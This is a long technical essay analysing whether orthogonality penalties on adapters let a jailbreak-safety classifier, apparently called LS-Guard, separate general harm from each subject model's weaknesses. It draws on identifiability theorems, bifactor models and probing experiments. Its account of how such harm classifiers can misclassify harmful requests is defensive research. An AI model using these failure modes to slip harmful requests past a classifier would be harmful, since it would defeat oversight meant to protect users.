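The covariance between readings along two directions matches the directions' ordinary dot product, up to a constant, only if all features have the same variance and none are correlated. Features of language don't meet these conditions. Suppose that mentions of weapons and mentions of injuries each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.9. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.9. A direction whose reading is uncorrelated with the first is (−0.9, 1), which lies at about 132 degrees to (1, 0). For these data, pushing those two directions toward a right angle would make their readings more correlated.

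Uncorrelated readings can still depend on each other, as the horizontal and vertical positions of points spread evenly around a circle do. So a cross-covariance penalty, the best of those in the table, would also allow some leakage. (If the readings jointly follow a normal distribution, uncorrelated does imply independent, but activations need not follow one.)

Teneggi and Sulam (2024) address the same distinction in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, which looks for the concepts that influence an image classifier. A concept such as "stripes" has a direction in activation space, and so does a linear classifier. They prove that, for activations with three or more dimensions, these directions being perpendicular is not equivalent to the concept and the prediction being statistically independent. Both the concept score and the prediction are computed from the same activations, so the data can make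 them dependent even when the directions are perpendicular. They therefore test for dependence directly instead of checking angles.

### The same classifier in different coordinates

Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates in which the network happens to represent its activations. Suppose that one linear layer feeds straight into another. Multiply the output of the first by an invertible matrix $T$ and the weights of the second by $T^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the network's final output is the same for every input. With

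$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

the output direction (1, 0) stays where it is, but (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). A right angle has turned into 45 degrees, and no information has gone anywhere, because the next layer undoes the change.

In the attention layers of real language models, the value projection produces vectors that the layer averages over positions in the text and then sends through an output projection, with no nonlinear step between the two projections. Within each attention head, one can therefore apply $T$ to the value projection and $T^{-1}$ to the output projection, adapters included. Every verdict stays the same, but $B_i^\top B_j$ at the value projection becomes $B_i^\top (T^\top T) B_j$, which changes LS-Guard's penalty.

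The matrix $T^\top T$ defines a different inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. For any two directions that don't lie on the same line, some inner product makes them perpendicular. The ordinary dot product is convenient, but it has no special connection to the difference between general harm and one model's weaknesses.

Perpendicular weights don't always mean different skills. Kawamoto and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The versions have the same architecture but different pretraining. Adapters trained for the same task, such as recognizing traffic signs, on different versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0002, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the adapters all learned their tasks, raising average accuracy from 59.9 to 90.3 percent over eight datasets.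 The researchers attribute the near-zero similarity partly to the coordinates in the attention heads, whose order and signs are arbitrary and differ between versions. This extreme case doesn't apply to LS-Guard, whose adapters share coordinates because they all attach to one frozen model.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

High-dimensional space has so much room that unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. To compare two adapters fairly, replace the columns of each $B$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same subspace, and call the results $U_i$ and $U_j$. The mean squared overlap is

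$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|U_i^\top U_j\|_F^2 ,$$

which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. If the subspaces are random, each of the $r^2$ entries in $U_i^\top U_j$ has an average square of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The expected overlap is therefore $r/d$. For rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions that is 16/4,096, or about 0.4 percent.

Random pairs also stay close to this average, nearly always between 0.3 and 0.5 percent. An overlap of 1 percent would be two and a half times the chance level, even though the typical angles would be about 84 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. An overlap of 0.4 percent after training would not be evidence of disentanglement, since adapters filled with random numbers overlap just as little.

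Trained adapters don't behave like random ones, however. When Kawamoto and colleagues trained two adapters on the same version of CLIP and the same task, changing only the random seed and using no penalty, the average cosine between their flattened weights was 0.424. For two different tasks on the same version, it was 0.014. They argue that the first figure is high because both runs start from the same frozen model and so first move in the same direction, the one that reduces the loss fastest.

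LS-Guard's adapters share a frozen model and have almost the same task, so they would probably overlap a good deal without the penalty. This fits Liang and Liao's plot, in which adapters trained without regularizers overlap. Under the penalty, a network can reduce this overlap by no longer storing common content in several adapters, but it can also keep storing that content and move each copy to its own direction.

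To tell whether the penalty had any effect, a developer would need to compare the final overlap for adapters trained with the penalty, adapters trained without it, and random subspaces of the same rank.

### A penalty that missed its own target

Kim tested whether orthogonal weights lead to different activations in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token of text to a few of them. Kim's model had about 130 million parameters and six layers with eight experts each, and the router sent each token to two experts per layer. Kim trained it on simple children's stories with a penalty on the squared cosine between the experts' flattened weights, at seven strengths from 0 to 0.2.

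| Penalty strength | Overlap of weights | Overlap of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

Both columns give mean squared cosines. The overlap of the weights rose under a penalty meant to reduce it. Kim's headline figure, an increase of up to 114 percent, is the result at strength 0.01, but at 0.2 the overlap was about five times the original. The overlap of the activations stayed near 0.57 throughout. Across the seven strengths, the correlation between the two kinds of overlap was −0.293 (p = 0.523).

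It is odd for a penalty to increase the quantity it penalizes, and an independent replication would be useful. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with normal training. There was little overlap to remove, since the experts' overlap before any penalty was 0.00054, which corresponds to angles of almost 89 degrees. But that was still more than 500 times the chance level, which is about one in a million because each flattened matrix has about a million entries.

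With only seven points, the correlation is weak evidence that weights and activations are unrelated. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.857 to 0.590, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The size of the activation overlap is more informative. A squared cosine of 0.57 means that two experts' outputs typically lie about 41 degrees apart, so the outputs are clearly not orthogonal, even though the experts' weights almost are. Some of this overlap could come from a constant that all experts add to their outputs, which would carry no information about the text.

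Kim offers two explanations. The first is that the constraint is weak, because it limits only the sum of the diagonal entries of $W_i^\top W_j$ and leaves the matrix otherwise free. The second is that experts contain nonlinear steps, which can change the angles between vectors. For example, (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular, but setting negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from (1, 1).

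The first explanation doesn't apply to LS-Guard. If LS-Guard's penalty reaches zero, the outputs of two adapters are exactly perpendicular at the adapted layer for every input, so an activation overlap of 0.57 is impossible there. The second explanation does apply, because nonlinear steps follow many of the adapted layers. Kim's results also show that adding a penalty to the loss doesn't ensure that training will reduce the penalty.

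The penalty had a small or erratic effect on the model's quality. On the children's stories, perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose from 5.94 to 6.00 at a penalty strength of 0.001, and the variation between random seeds quadrupled. On a large set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity improved slightly, from 3.76 to 3.73. On a third, smaller dataset, results varied too much between seeds to support any conclusion.

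### Exact orthogonality without separation

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the outputs of adapters exactly orthogonal and tested whether this helped keep concepts separate. This avoided the problem of a penalty that fails to produce orthogonality. Each adapter taught an image generator one concept, such as a particular object, and the goal was to merge two adapters and generate an image showing both concepts.

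Their method uses random masks to let only one adapter contribute to each number in the layer's output, so the dot product of the two masked outputs is zero for any input. Because masking by itself damages images, they compared this with ordinary dropout, which masks the same share of each adapter's output but lets the adapters overlap. They also compared it with a direct merge, which just adds the two outputs.

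They trained adapters for 30 concepts, merged all 435 pairs, and generated four images per pair with each method, starting from the same random noise. Five people saw reference images of the two concepts and chose which of two merged images better represented both. Orthogonal merging won 52.7 percent of its comparisons with plain dropout. The direct merge, which leaves the interference between adapters in place, beat dropout in 84.0 percent of comparisons and orthogonal merging in 81.3 percent.

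With 1,740 comparisons, a lead of 52.7 to 47.3 may be slightly more than luck. But the orthogonal images also scored slightly higher on five automatic measures of image quality, which are unrelated to concepts, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the better image quality. They conclude that orthogonality brought no real benefit in separating or combining concepts, and they suspect that some of the interference in the direct merge is useful.

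In one of the paper's preliminary results, which is just as relevant to LS-Guard, a single adapter still produced a recognizable version of its concept after dropout had removed 90 percent of its output, though image quality suffered. The dropout masks are random and change as the image is generated, so some of this resilience may come from averaging. But the result suggests that an adapter spreads its concept over many output coordinates. If so, one could split a single adapter's output into two halves that share no coordinates, and the halves would be perfectly orthogonal but show the same object, as in the self-harm example, this time in a real network.

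In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied the masks after training, to adapters that had each learned a concept alone. A penalty applied during training can influence what an adapter learns, and the experiments didn't test that effect.

### Where less overlap did help

The best evidence for orthogonality penalties comes from *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) and concerns penalties applied during training. DYME is designed to stop an image generator from depicting chosen concepts, such as copyrighted characters. It has a separate adapter for each concept and activates only the ones needed for a given request. Adapters can interfere with each other when several are active at once.

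Liu and colleagues asked the system for images of two concepts it was supposed to erase and counted how often a classifier still found at least one of them.

| Orthogonality constraint during training | Images with an erased concept |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| DYME's penalty on weights | 34.5% |
| $B_i^\top B_j = 0$ | 19.0% |
| DYME's penalty on activations | 8.5% |
| DYME's penalties on weights and activations | 2.0% |

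The condition in the third row is the one LS-Guard's penalty is meant to produce, and it cut failures by more than half. With five concepts at once, DYME's two penalties together reduced failures from 58.5 to 6.0 percent. So encouraging orthogonality during training can make adapters much easier to combine.

The penalty on activations did far better than either constraint on weights. It compares the changes that two adapters make to a layer's output on actual prompts. It keeps falling as the cosine drops below zero, so it rewards adapters for changing the output in opposite directions and is not strictly an orthogonality penalty. Under some simplifying assumptions, DYME's penalty on weights makes two adapters' outputs perpendicular when they receive the same input, but not when their inputs differ. The condition $B_i^\top B_j = 0$ makes them perpendicular in both cases, which may be why it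 did better than DYME's penalty in the table.

DYME's training data assigned each adapter one named concept to erase, so the orthogonality penalty only had to keep the adapters from interfering with each other. DYME's success therefore doesn't show that orthogonality sorts features into the right components. LS-Guard's data don't assign features to components. Self-harm requests occur in the data for every subject model, and no label marks them as general.

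Su and colleagues also report encouraging results from merging the adapters of up to ten documents in language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. With ordinary document adapters, performance often fell as the number of documents grew, but it was usually steadier with adapters that had orthogonal input directions. The pattern varied between datasets and models, and they say their method does not guarantee separation. The orthogonal versions also have a separate task adapter, trained first and then frozen, which the ordinary version lacks. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning the task separately before training any document adapter, rather than from orthogonality.

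Research on mixture-of-experts models suggests the same. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, argue that experts can produce orthogonal outputs without specializing. An expert can respond strongly to tokens meant for another expert and still produce an output orthogonal to that expert's, because orthogonality does not constrain the strength of the response. They add that orthogonal vectors are easy to find in high dimensions. When they tried a penalty that makes the router's vectors for different experts orthogonal, the gains were limited. The vectors were already close to orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.15, although this is about seven times the chance level for vectors of that dimension.

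Lv and colleagues' own loss term did better. It penalizes an expert for responding too strongly to the kind of token the router sends to other experts, which ties each expert to the inputs it handles. It raised a 15-billion-parameter model's scores on several benchmarks, for example from 63.5 to 64.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But more specialization was not always better, since a smaller model's performance fell when they made the constraint too strict.

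Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, also trained the router to concentrate more strongly on a few experts within each group while keeping the load even between groups. They put no penalty on the experts' weights. Their 7-billion-parameter model had 5.6 percent lower perplexity than OLMoE-7B, a comparable open model. The experts had less in common because they trained on different inputs, whereas LS-Guard's model-specific adapters all train on much the same kinds of harmful request.

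## When theory guarantees a unique split

Many different splits bring an orthogonality penalty to zero, so something else has to single out the intended one, such as another loss term, the way the developer groups the data, or a fact about how harm and weaknesses occur in text. Identifiability theorems state which combinations of these are enough. The theorems closest to LS-Guard cover linear classifiers trained on several environments, which are groups of data that each come from one source, such as one subject model.

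### Linear classifiers

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, wanted a classifier that works on kinds of data absent from training. They start with one linear classifier per training environment, which scores an input by its dot product with a weight vector $w_i$, and write

$$w_i = w_c + E\,a_i .$$

Here $w_c$ is common to all environments, the $k$ columns of $E$ are specific directions, and $a_i$ gives the weight of each direction in environment $i$. Many choices of $w_c$ fit the same classifiers. For example, if $w_1 = (1, 2)$ and $w_2 = (1, -1)$, the common part could be (1, 0), which leaves (0, 2) and (0, −1), or the average, (1, 0.5), which leaves (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5).

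Requiring orthogonality makes the split in this example unique. If there is only one specific direction, it must be (0, 1), because the two classifiers differ only along it. Of all the possible common parts, only (1, 0) is perpendicular to it. Piratla and colleagues prove more generally that if the classifiers together span $k+1$ dimensions and $k$ is smaller than the number of environments, requiring $w_c$ to be perpendicular to the specific directions makes it unique. They also argue that (1, 0) is a better choice than the average for new environments. A feature that indicates harm in one environment and harmlessness in another can't be relied on in a third.

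A unique split can still misdescribe the factors. The lemma recovers only the part of the general direction that is perpendicular to every specific direction. If general harm lay along (1, 0.5), the result would still be (1, 0), and the remaining (0, 0.5) would count as specific. This split is sensible for prediction in new environments but misleading for someone who wants to know what each part contains.

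Piratla and colleagues split only the network's final layer because they were unsure whether the linear analysis holds for several stacked nonlinear layers, whereas LS-Guard has adapters on every linear layer. Piratla and colleagues also trained the common part to predict the label by itself, which none of LS-Guard's three loss terms does.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, prove a related result for CARE, a method for finding the direction of a concept, such as harm, in a language model's activations. In their model, harmful inputs from environment $j$ have average activations $s_j$ and harmless inputs have average activations $-s_j$. Both kinds are equally common, and both have Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Each signal has the form

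$$s_j = v^* + g\,v_j ,$$

where $v^*$ is the general harm direction and $v_j$ is specific to the environment. All these vectors have length 1, each $v_j$ is perpendicular to $v^*$, and $g$ is greater than 1.

CARE learns one shared direction $w$ and a residual direction for each environment, which it forces to be perpendicular to $w$. It minimizes a weighted sum of two losses. The joint loss measures how well the shared direction and the residual predict the label together, and the signal loss measures how well the residual predicts it alone. Karlekar and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the shared direction equals $v^*$ and the residuals equal the $v_j$, provided that there are coefficients $q_j$, positive or negative, with

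$$\sum_j q_j = 1, \qquad \sum_j q_j v_j = 0 .$$

The proof is short. Let $z$ be the score $w \cdot s_j$ of the shared direction on one signal. The best residual points along whatever $w$ leaves of the signal, so by Pythagoras its score is $\sqrt{1+g^2-z^2}$. Both losses therefore depend on $w$ only through $z$. Near $z = 1$, raising $z$ lowers the joint loss and increases the signal loss, and the right weights balance the two so that their sum has its only minimum at $z = 1$. Since $v^*$ scores exactly 1 on every signal, it reaches this minimum everywhere, and any competitor must do the same. Multiplying the scores by $q_j$ and adding them up gives

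$$1 = w \cdot \sum_j q_j s_j = w \cdot v^* .$$

Two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 1 are identical, so $w = v^*$.

Because $g$ must exceed 1, each environment's specific signal must be stronger than the general one. If $g$ were below 1, raising $z$ near 1 would increase both losses, and no positive weights could balance them. In safety classifiers, the general signal is probably the stronger one, since most of what makes a request harmful doesn't depend on the subject model. All environments must also have the same $g$.

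The weights are also a problem, because the right ones depend on $g$ and the noise, and a developer knows neither. When the noise is negligible, the formula in the proof gives the signal loss about 0.40 times the weight of the joint loss for $g = 2$, and about 0.76 times for $g = 3$. Karlekar and colleagues choose the weights by validation, which doesn't guarantee that the minimum is at $z = 1$. If the minimum were at $z = 0.9$, a shared direction about 26 degrees from $v^*$ could be optimal.

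### What the condition on the specific directions demands

The condition on the $q_j$ means that some weighted sum of the signals cancels all the specific parts and leaves $v^*$. This is impossible when the specific directions are linearly independent, because then the specific parts cancel only if every $q_j$ is zero. But linear independence is the natural assumption for a group of language models that each have their own weakness.

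With two environments, the condition holds only if $v_2 = -v_1$. Anything that indicates harm in one environment would have to indicate harmlessness equally strongly in the other. Two of the three tasks in Karlekar and colleagues' experiments have only two environments.

The following counterexample is a derivation from their formulas and does not come from their paper. Take

$$v^* = (1,0,0), \quad v_1 = (0,1,0), \quad v_2 = (0,0,1), \quad g = 2 .$$

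The signals are $s_1 = (1, 2, 0)$ and $s_2 = (1, 0, 2)$. The vector $w = (-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ has length 1, because $\tfrac19 + \tfrac49 + \tfrac49 = 1$. It scores $-\tfrac13 + \tfrac43 = 1$ on both signals, as $v^*$ does, so it minimizes the same loss. But $w$ points partly against general harm and includes both models' weaknesses in the shared direction.

The table shows the two splits, along with the one that Piratla and colleagues' formula gives for these signals with a single specific direction.

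| Shared part | Left for model 1 | Left for model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (4/3, 4/3, −2/3) | (4/3, −2/3, 4/3) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) |

In every row, the shared part is perpendicular to both remainders, and adding it to them gives back the original signals. In the first two rows, the remainders are also perpendicular to each other, so even a penalty on every pair of components would be zero for both splits. (CARE itself could not produce the last row, because (1, 1, 1) is longer than 1 and its normalized version scores about 1.7 on each signal.)

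The difference would show up on a new subject model. Suppose a third model has a weakness in a fourth dimension, so that its signal is (1, 0, 0, 2). The true direction $v^*$ scores 1 on this signal, but $w$ scores −1/3, so $w$ would tend to classify harmful inputs as harmless.

The bad solution is the mirror image of the good one across the plane containing the two signals. Reflection leaves the signals in place and preserves all lengths and angles, so it doesn't change any loss in CARE's proposition. Reflection is a problem unless $v^*$ lies in the span of the signals, which is equivalent to the condition on the $q_j$. So in this model the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

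With more dimensions there are many more solutions, because $w$ can include any direction perpendicular to all the signals. If $m$ subject models have mutually perpendicular weaknesses of the same strength $g$, a typical solution has a cosine of about $m/(m+g^2)$ with $v^*$. For six models and $g = 2$ that is 0.6, or an angle of 53 degrees, and two training runs from different random starts would differ by about as much. With 36 models the cosine rises to 0.9, so adding subject models helps even when the theorem's condition fails.

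The condition can hold when the weaknesses are different mixtures of a few common tricks. Any three distinct directions in a plane satisfy it. For example, one model might be vulnerable to role-play, (1, 0), another to translated requests, (0, 1), and a third to a mixture of the two, (0.6, 0.8). The coefficients 1.5, 2 and −2.5 sum to 1, and the three directions weighted by them add to zero. But coefficients this large amplify estimation errors in the signals, by a factor of about 3.5 if the errors are independent. For three directions spaced evenly around a circle, the factor is only 0.58.

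CARE lets residuals overlap, so it can represent models that share tricks. LS-Guard's penalty covers every pair of adapters, so it pushes the model-specific ones toward linear independence, where the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique split. The theorem doesn't match LS-Guard exactly, because adapters are matrices and LS-Guard is not linear, but the penalty still pushes away from the conditions for this kind of uniqueness.

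Piratla and colleagues' lemma has the same requirement in another form. Both results fail when all the specific parts have the same nonzero component along some direction, as linearly independent parts always do. In the counterexample, that direction is (0, 1, 1), and adding it to $v^*$ gives the (1, 1, 1) in the table.

A quirk common to all the sampled models has the same effect. If all six of LS-Guard's subject models gave in to the same role-play prompt or used the same refusal phrase, that feature would be constant across environments and so would count as general under the theory. A seventh model might not share it, but no analysis of the first six could reveal this.

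### The bifactor model in psychology

Psychologists have worked with a very similar split since 1937. In the bifactor model, every item on a test measures one general factor, such as intelligence, and one group factor, such as verbal ability, and all the factors are uncorrelated. *Identifiability of Bifactor Models* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact conditions under which the standard linear version is identifiable. At least three items must measure each group factor, and at least three groups must contain an item that measures the general factor. (Two groups can be enough if one of them meets a stricter condition.) The pattern of zeros, which shows which group factors each item does not measure, matters as much as orthogonality. For orthogonal factors in general, *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) also requires that no two factors have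 their zeros in exactly the same places.

Even an identifiable bifactor model that fits well may not describe how the data arose. A common alternative is the higher-order model, in which the general factor affects the items only through the group factors. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* cites simulations by Morgan, Hodge, Wells and Watkins in which the higher-order model was true, yet fit statistics favored the bifactor model 64 to 83 percent of the time. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) simulated data with no general factor, only abilities that influence one another directly. They concluded that such a network could plausibly explain why the bifactor model fits real intelligence data better. They found no bias in the fit measures, but when neither model is true, the more flexible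 one has an advantage.

The debate over the "p factor", a proposed general liability to mental disorder, shows how a general factor can change its meaning. *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* (Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 82 bifactor studies in which at least 50 had anomalous results, such as a specific factor with almost no variance. When a specific factor collapses, the general factor takes over its content. In one well-known study, the general factor correlated at 0.997 with the factor for thought disorders alone. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023) defends the general factor with data on 2,232 twins, in which it came out much the same however it was modeled. But the paper calls the meaning of the leftover specific factors "dubious". This suggests that a model-specific adapter may not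 be readable as a list of that model's vulnerabilities.

Heinrich and colleagues recommend choosing one domain in advance as the reference that defines the general factor. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to train the shared component first, on data the developer has chosen to represent harm in general. LS-Guard's stability term would then preserve something meaningful.

### When harm and weaknesses occur together

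The bifactor model needs the general factor to be uncorrelated with the group factors. Otherwise, as Qiao, Chen and Ying (2024) explain in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, the solution can be rotated. A group factor can absorb some of the general factor while the items' loadings change to compensate, without changing the model's predictions.

This assumption is hard to believe for safety data. People write jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, mostly to obtain harmful answers, so wording that exploits a model's weakness will appear mainly in harmful requests. Let $G$ be how harmful a request is and $M$ how strongly its wording exploits one model's weakness. Suppose each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

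No split into uncorrelated parts can contain both $G$ and $M$. We can keep $G$ as the shared part and use $M - 0.8G$ as the specific part, or keep $M$ as the specific part and use $G - 0.8M$ as the shared part, and there are infinitely many other options. In the first split, a very harmful request with highly effective wording (for example, $G = 2$ and $M = 1.6$) scores 0 on the specific part, while an equally harmful request in neutral wording ($M = 0$) scores −1.6. The specific part therefore measures how surprising the wording is, given how harmful the request is, and retains only 36 percent of the variance of $M$.

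LS-Guard avoids this distortion because its penalty compares weights and doesn't force readings to be uncorrelated. For the same reason, a theorem that assumes uncorrelated factors gives no guarantee for LS-Guard.

CARE's proposition is less restrictive because it allows correlated readings. In its model, the readings along $v^*$ and $v_j$ both rise with the label, so they are correlated within each environment. The way the signals differ between environments separates them.

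Developers can also reduce the correlation by collecting harmless prompts in jailbreak wording and harmful prompts in plain wording. The refusal data that Karlekar and colleagues used contain all four combinations of harmfulness and wording. Profiling subject models with malicious queries, as Liang and Liao did, would not by itself supply the harmless prompts.

### Nonlinear networks

The problem is much harder for nonlinear networks without extra information. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabeled data alone cannot determine a disentangled representation without restrictions on the model. They showed that for any set of two or more continuous, statistically independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends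 on every old one.

Normal distributions give the simplest case. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and standard normal, so are

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2} .$$

A model built on $u_1$ and $u_2$ can produce exactly the same data as one built on $z_1$ and $z_2$. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate the pair and convert back. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for correlated factors but did not prove it.

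They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods that encourage disentanglement, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of images. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. These methods encode an image as a probability distribution over codes and penalize dependence between the dimensions of codes sampled from it. Researchers normally use the distribution's mean as the representation. As the penalty got stronger, the dimensions of the sampled codes became less correlated, but for most methods the dimensions of the means became more correlated.

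The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to LS-Guard because it trains with safety labels and a record of which subject model wrote each response. Locatello and colleagues stress that a method can succeed when its assumptions match the structure of the data.

Paired data are one such source of structure. Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, consider two views of the same item, such as an image and a sound recording of one event:

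$$x^{(1)} = h_1(z, c_1), \qquad x^{(2)} = h_2(z, c_2) .$$

The shared content $z$ is the same in both views, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are each private to one view. The functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ are unknown, smooth and invertible, so each view retains all the information about its shared and private content. Lyu and colleagues assume that $z$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent, that their dimensions are known and that data are unlimited. They train one invertible encoder per view, each with a shared and a private output, and make the shared outputs match as closely as possible across pairs.

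They prove that the shared output then equals $z$ up to an invertible function, so it has all the information in $z$ and none from $c_1$ or $c_2$. If $c_1$ varies while $z$ and $c_2$ stay fixed, the second view doesn't change, so its shared output doesn't either. The first view's shared output has to match the second's, so it can't depend on $c_1$.

The private part needs a further constraint. An encoder could output $z$ as the shared part and $c_1 + z$ as the private part. It would still be invertible, and its shared outputs would match across views. Lyu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the two outputs to be statistically independent. With that constraint, the private output equals $c_1$ up to an invertible function. Perpendicular weights would not ensure this independence.

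Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied pairs made by altering an example, such as by cropping or recoloring an image. They too recover the shared content up to an invertible function, but they allow the features that change to depend on the content. So with the right pairs, the shared part can be recovered even when the factors are correlated. This result does not cover the private part.

Researchers can recover individual factors if the views are linear mixtures of them. *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (Pandeva and Forré, 2022) shows that two or more views are enough to determine how many sources are shared and how each view mixes its sources, up to the order and sign of the sources. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, any noise must be Gaussian and independent of them, and no source's contribution to a view may be a linear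 combination of the others'. Non-Gaussian sources are necessary here because of the rotation that makes $u_1$ and $u_2$ indistinguishable from $z_1$ and $z_2$.

*Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (Richard, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) allows Gaussian shared components if there are at least three views and the noise affects the components differently across views. The paper also found that identifiable components can still be hard to estimate. When two components were nearly tied in the ranking that a standard method uses, a small error in the estimated covariances was enough to mix them up.

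### The pairs that LS-Guard does not use

The theorems on paired views do not apply to LS-Guard, because its training loss treats every exchange as a separate example. The profiling data include responses from several subject models to each query, so one could treat each exchange as a view of the query. But no term in the loss compares the shared adapter's output for Claude's response with its output for Mistral's response to the same query.

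A developer could add such a term, but other assumptions would still fail. Whether a model refuses depends on how harmful the query is, so the private content of a response is not independent of the shared content. This violates the assumption made by Lyu and colleagues and the stricter one made by Pandeva and Forré. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that this dependence is less of a problem when recovering only the shared part. A safety classifier is also far from invertible, since it reduces a whole exchange to a label. The decoder in Domain Separation Networks, which rebuilds the input from both codes, comes closer to meeting the invertibility requirement.

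A matching term might also produce the wrong split. The query is the only text that appears word for word in every view, so the shared output could match perfectly by encoding the query and ignoring the response. It would then contain the query's topic, language and harmfulness, but nothing about whether the model complied. The shared adapter has to use the response to apply the kind of general knowledge that Liang and Liao want it to hold, such as the rule that working instructions for a bomb are unsafe whichever model wrote them.

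The theorems on paired views show when it is possible to recover content that the views have in common. LS-Guard needs to find rules that work for every subject model, and these may apply to content that differs from one response to the next. Piratla and colleagues and Karlekar and colleagues study common rules, defining the shared part as a direction that predicts the label in every environment. Their results don't require paired data, but they cover only a single linear layer and require that the environment-specific directions are not all independent of one another.

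## Audits that measure what each part holds

The identifiability theorems don't cover a network like LS-Guard, so researchers have to measure what its parts hold. One way is to train a fresh probe on a single part and see what it can recover. Another is to change the data, or swap one part for another, and measure the effect on accuracy. Researchers have done both with models whose parts are orthogonal or nearly so.

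### CARE when the usual correlation breaks

The results most favorable to orthogonal splits come from CARE, the method that learns a shared direction for a concept and a perpendicular residual for each environment. Karlekar and colleagues tested it on three concepts, using activations from GPT-2, Gemma-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3B. The first concept was the harmfulness of a prompt (the "refusal" task), and its two environments were direct requests and requests disguised with role-play, hypotheticals or obfuscation. The second was the toxicity of a statement about a demographic group, with eight groups as the environments. The third was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and its environments were simple subjects and subjects with a relative clause.

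In the refusal and grammar tasks, the environment strongly predicted the label in the training data. For example, 95 percent of the harmless prompts were direct and 95 percent of the harmful ones were disguised, so a probe could score 95 percent by detecting disguise and ignoring harm. The test sets kept, removed or reversed this pattern. A probe that detected only disguise would score 50 percent when the pattern was removed and 5 percent when it was reversed. In the toxicity task, the test sets changed how often each group appeared.

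CARE provides two probes, one that uses the shared direction alone and one that adds the residual for the known environment. In 28 of 30 combinations of concept, model, layer and test set, one of the two was significantly more accurate than every other method. This comparison uses whichever CARE probe did better, but a developer would have to choose one in advance. On refusal with Qwen2.5-7B at layer 10, even the best probe scored only 44.5 percent under reversed correlation, which is worse than random guessing.

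The shared direction also transferred to five demographic groups absent from training, where it was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons. Karlekar and colleagues then tested the Gemma-2B refusal probes on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate safety benchmark, split equally between harmful and harmless prompts and between direct and disguised ones. The shared direction scored 79.7 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the best alternative. For the two Qwen2.5-7B layers, its lead was only 3.0 and 3.5 points.

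This is good evidence that a shared direction can work on new data, but much weaker evidence about orthogonality, because one of the losing methods was orthogonal too. That baseline, which Karlekar and colleagues call post-hoc, fits an ordinary logistic regression to the pooled data and uses the result as the shared direction. It then fits a correction for each environment and deletes the part parallel to the shared direction, which leaves each correction exactly perpendicular to it, as in CARE.

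The table gives the scores on refusal for Gemma-2B at layer 10.

| Probe | Usual correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, shared direction | 94.3% | 71.0% | 47.0% |
| Post-hoc, with residual | 95.0% | 59.2% | 23.6% |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, with residual | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

Under reversed correlation, the two methods' shared directions score 34.5 points apart, even though both methods have orthogonal residuals. Orthogonality alone is therefore not enough to make a shared direction robust. The post-hoc method was unlikely to produce a robust one because it fixes the shared direction before computing the residuals. Its shared direction scores about the same as plain logistic regression, which gets 46.5 percent.

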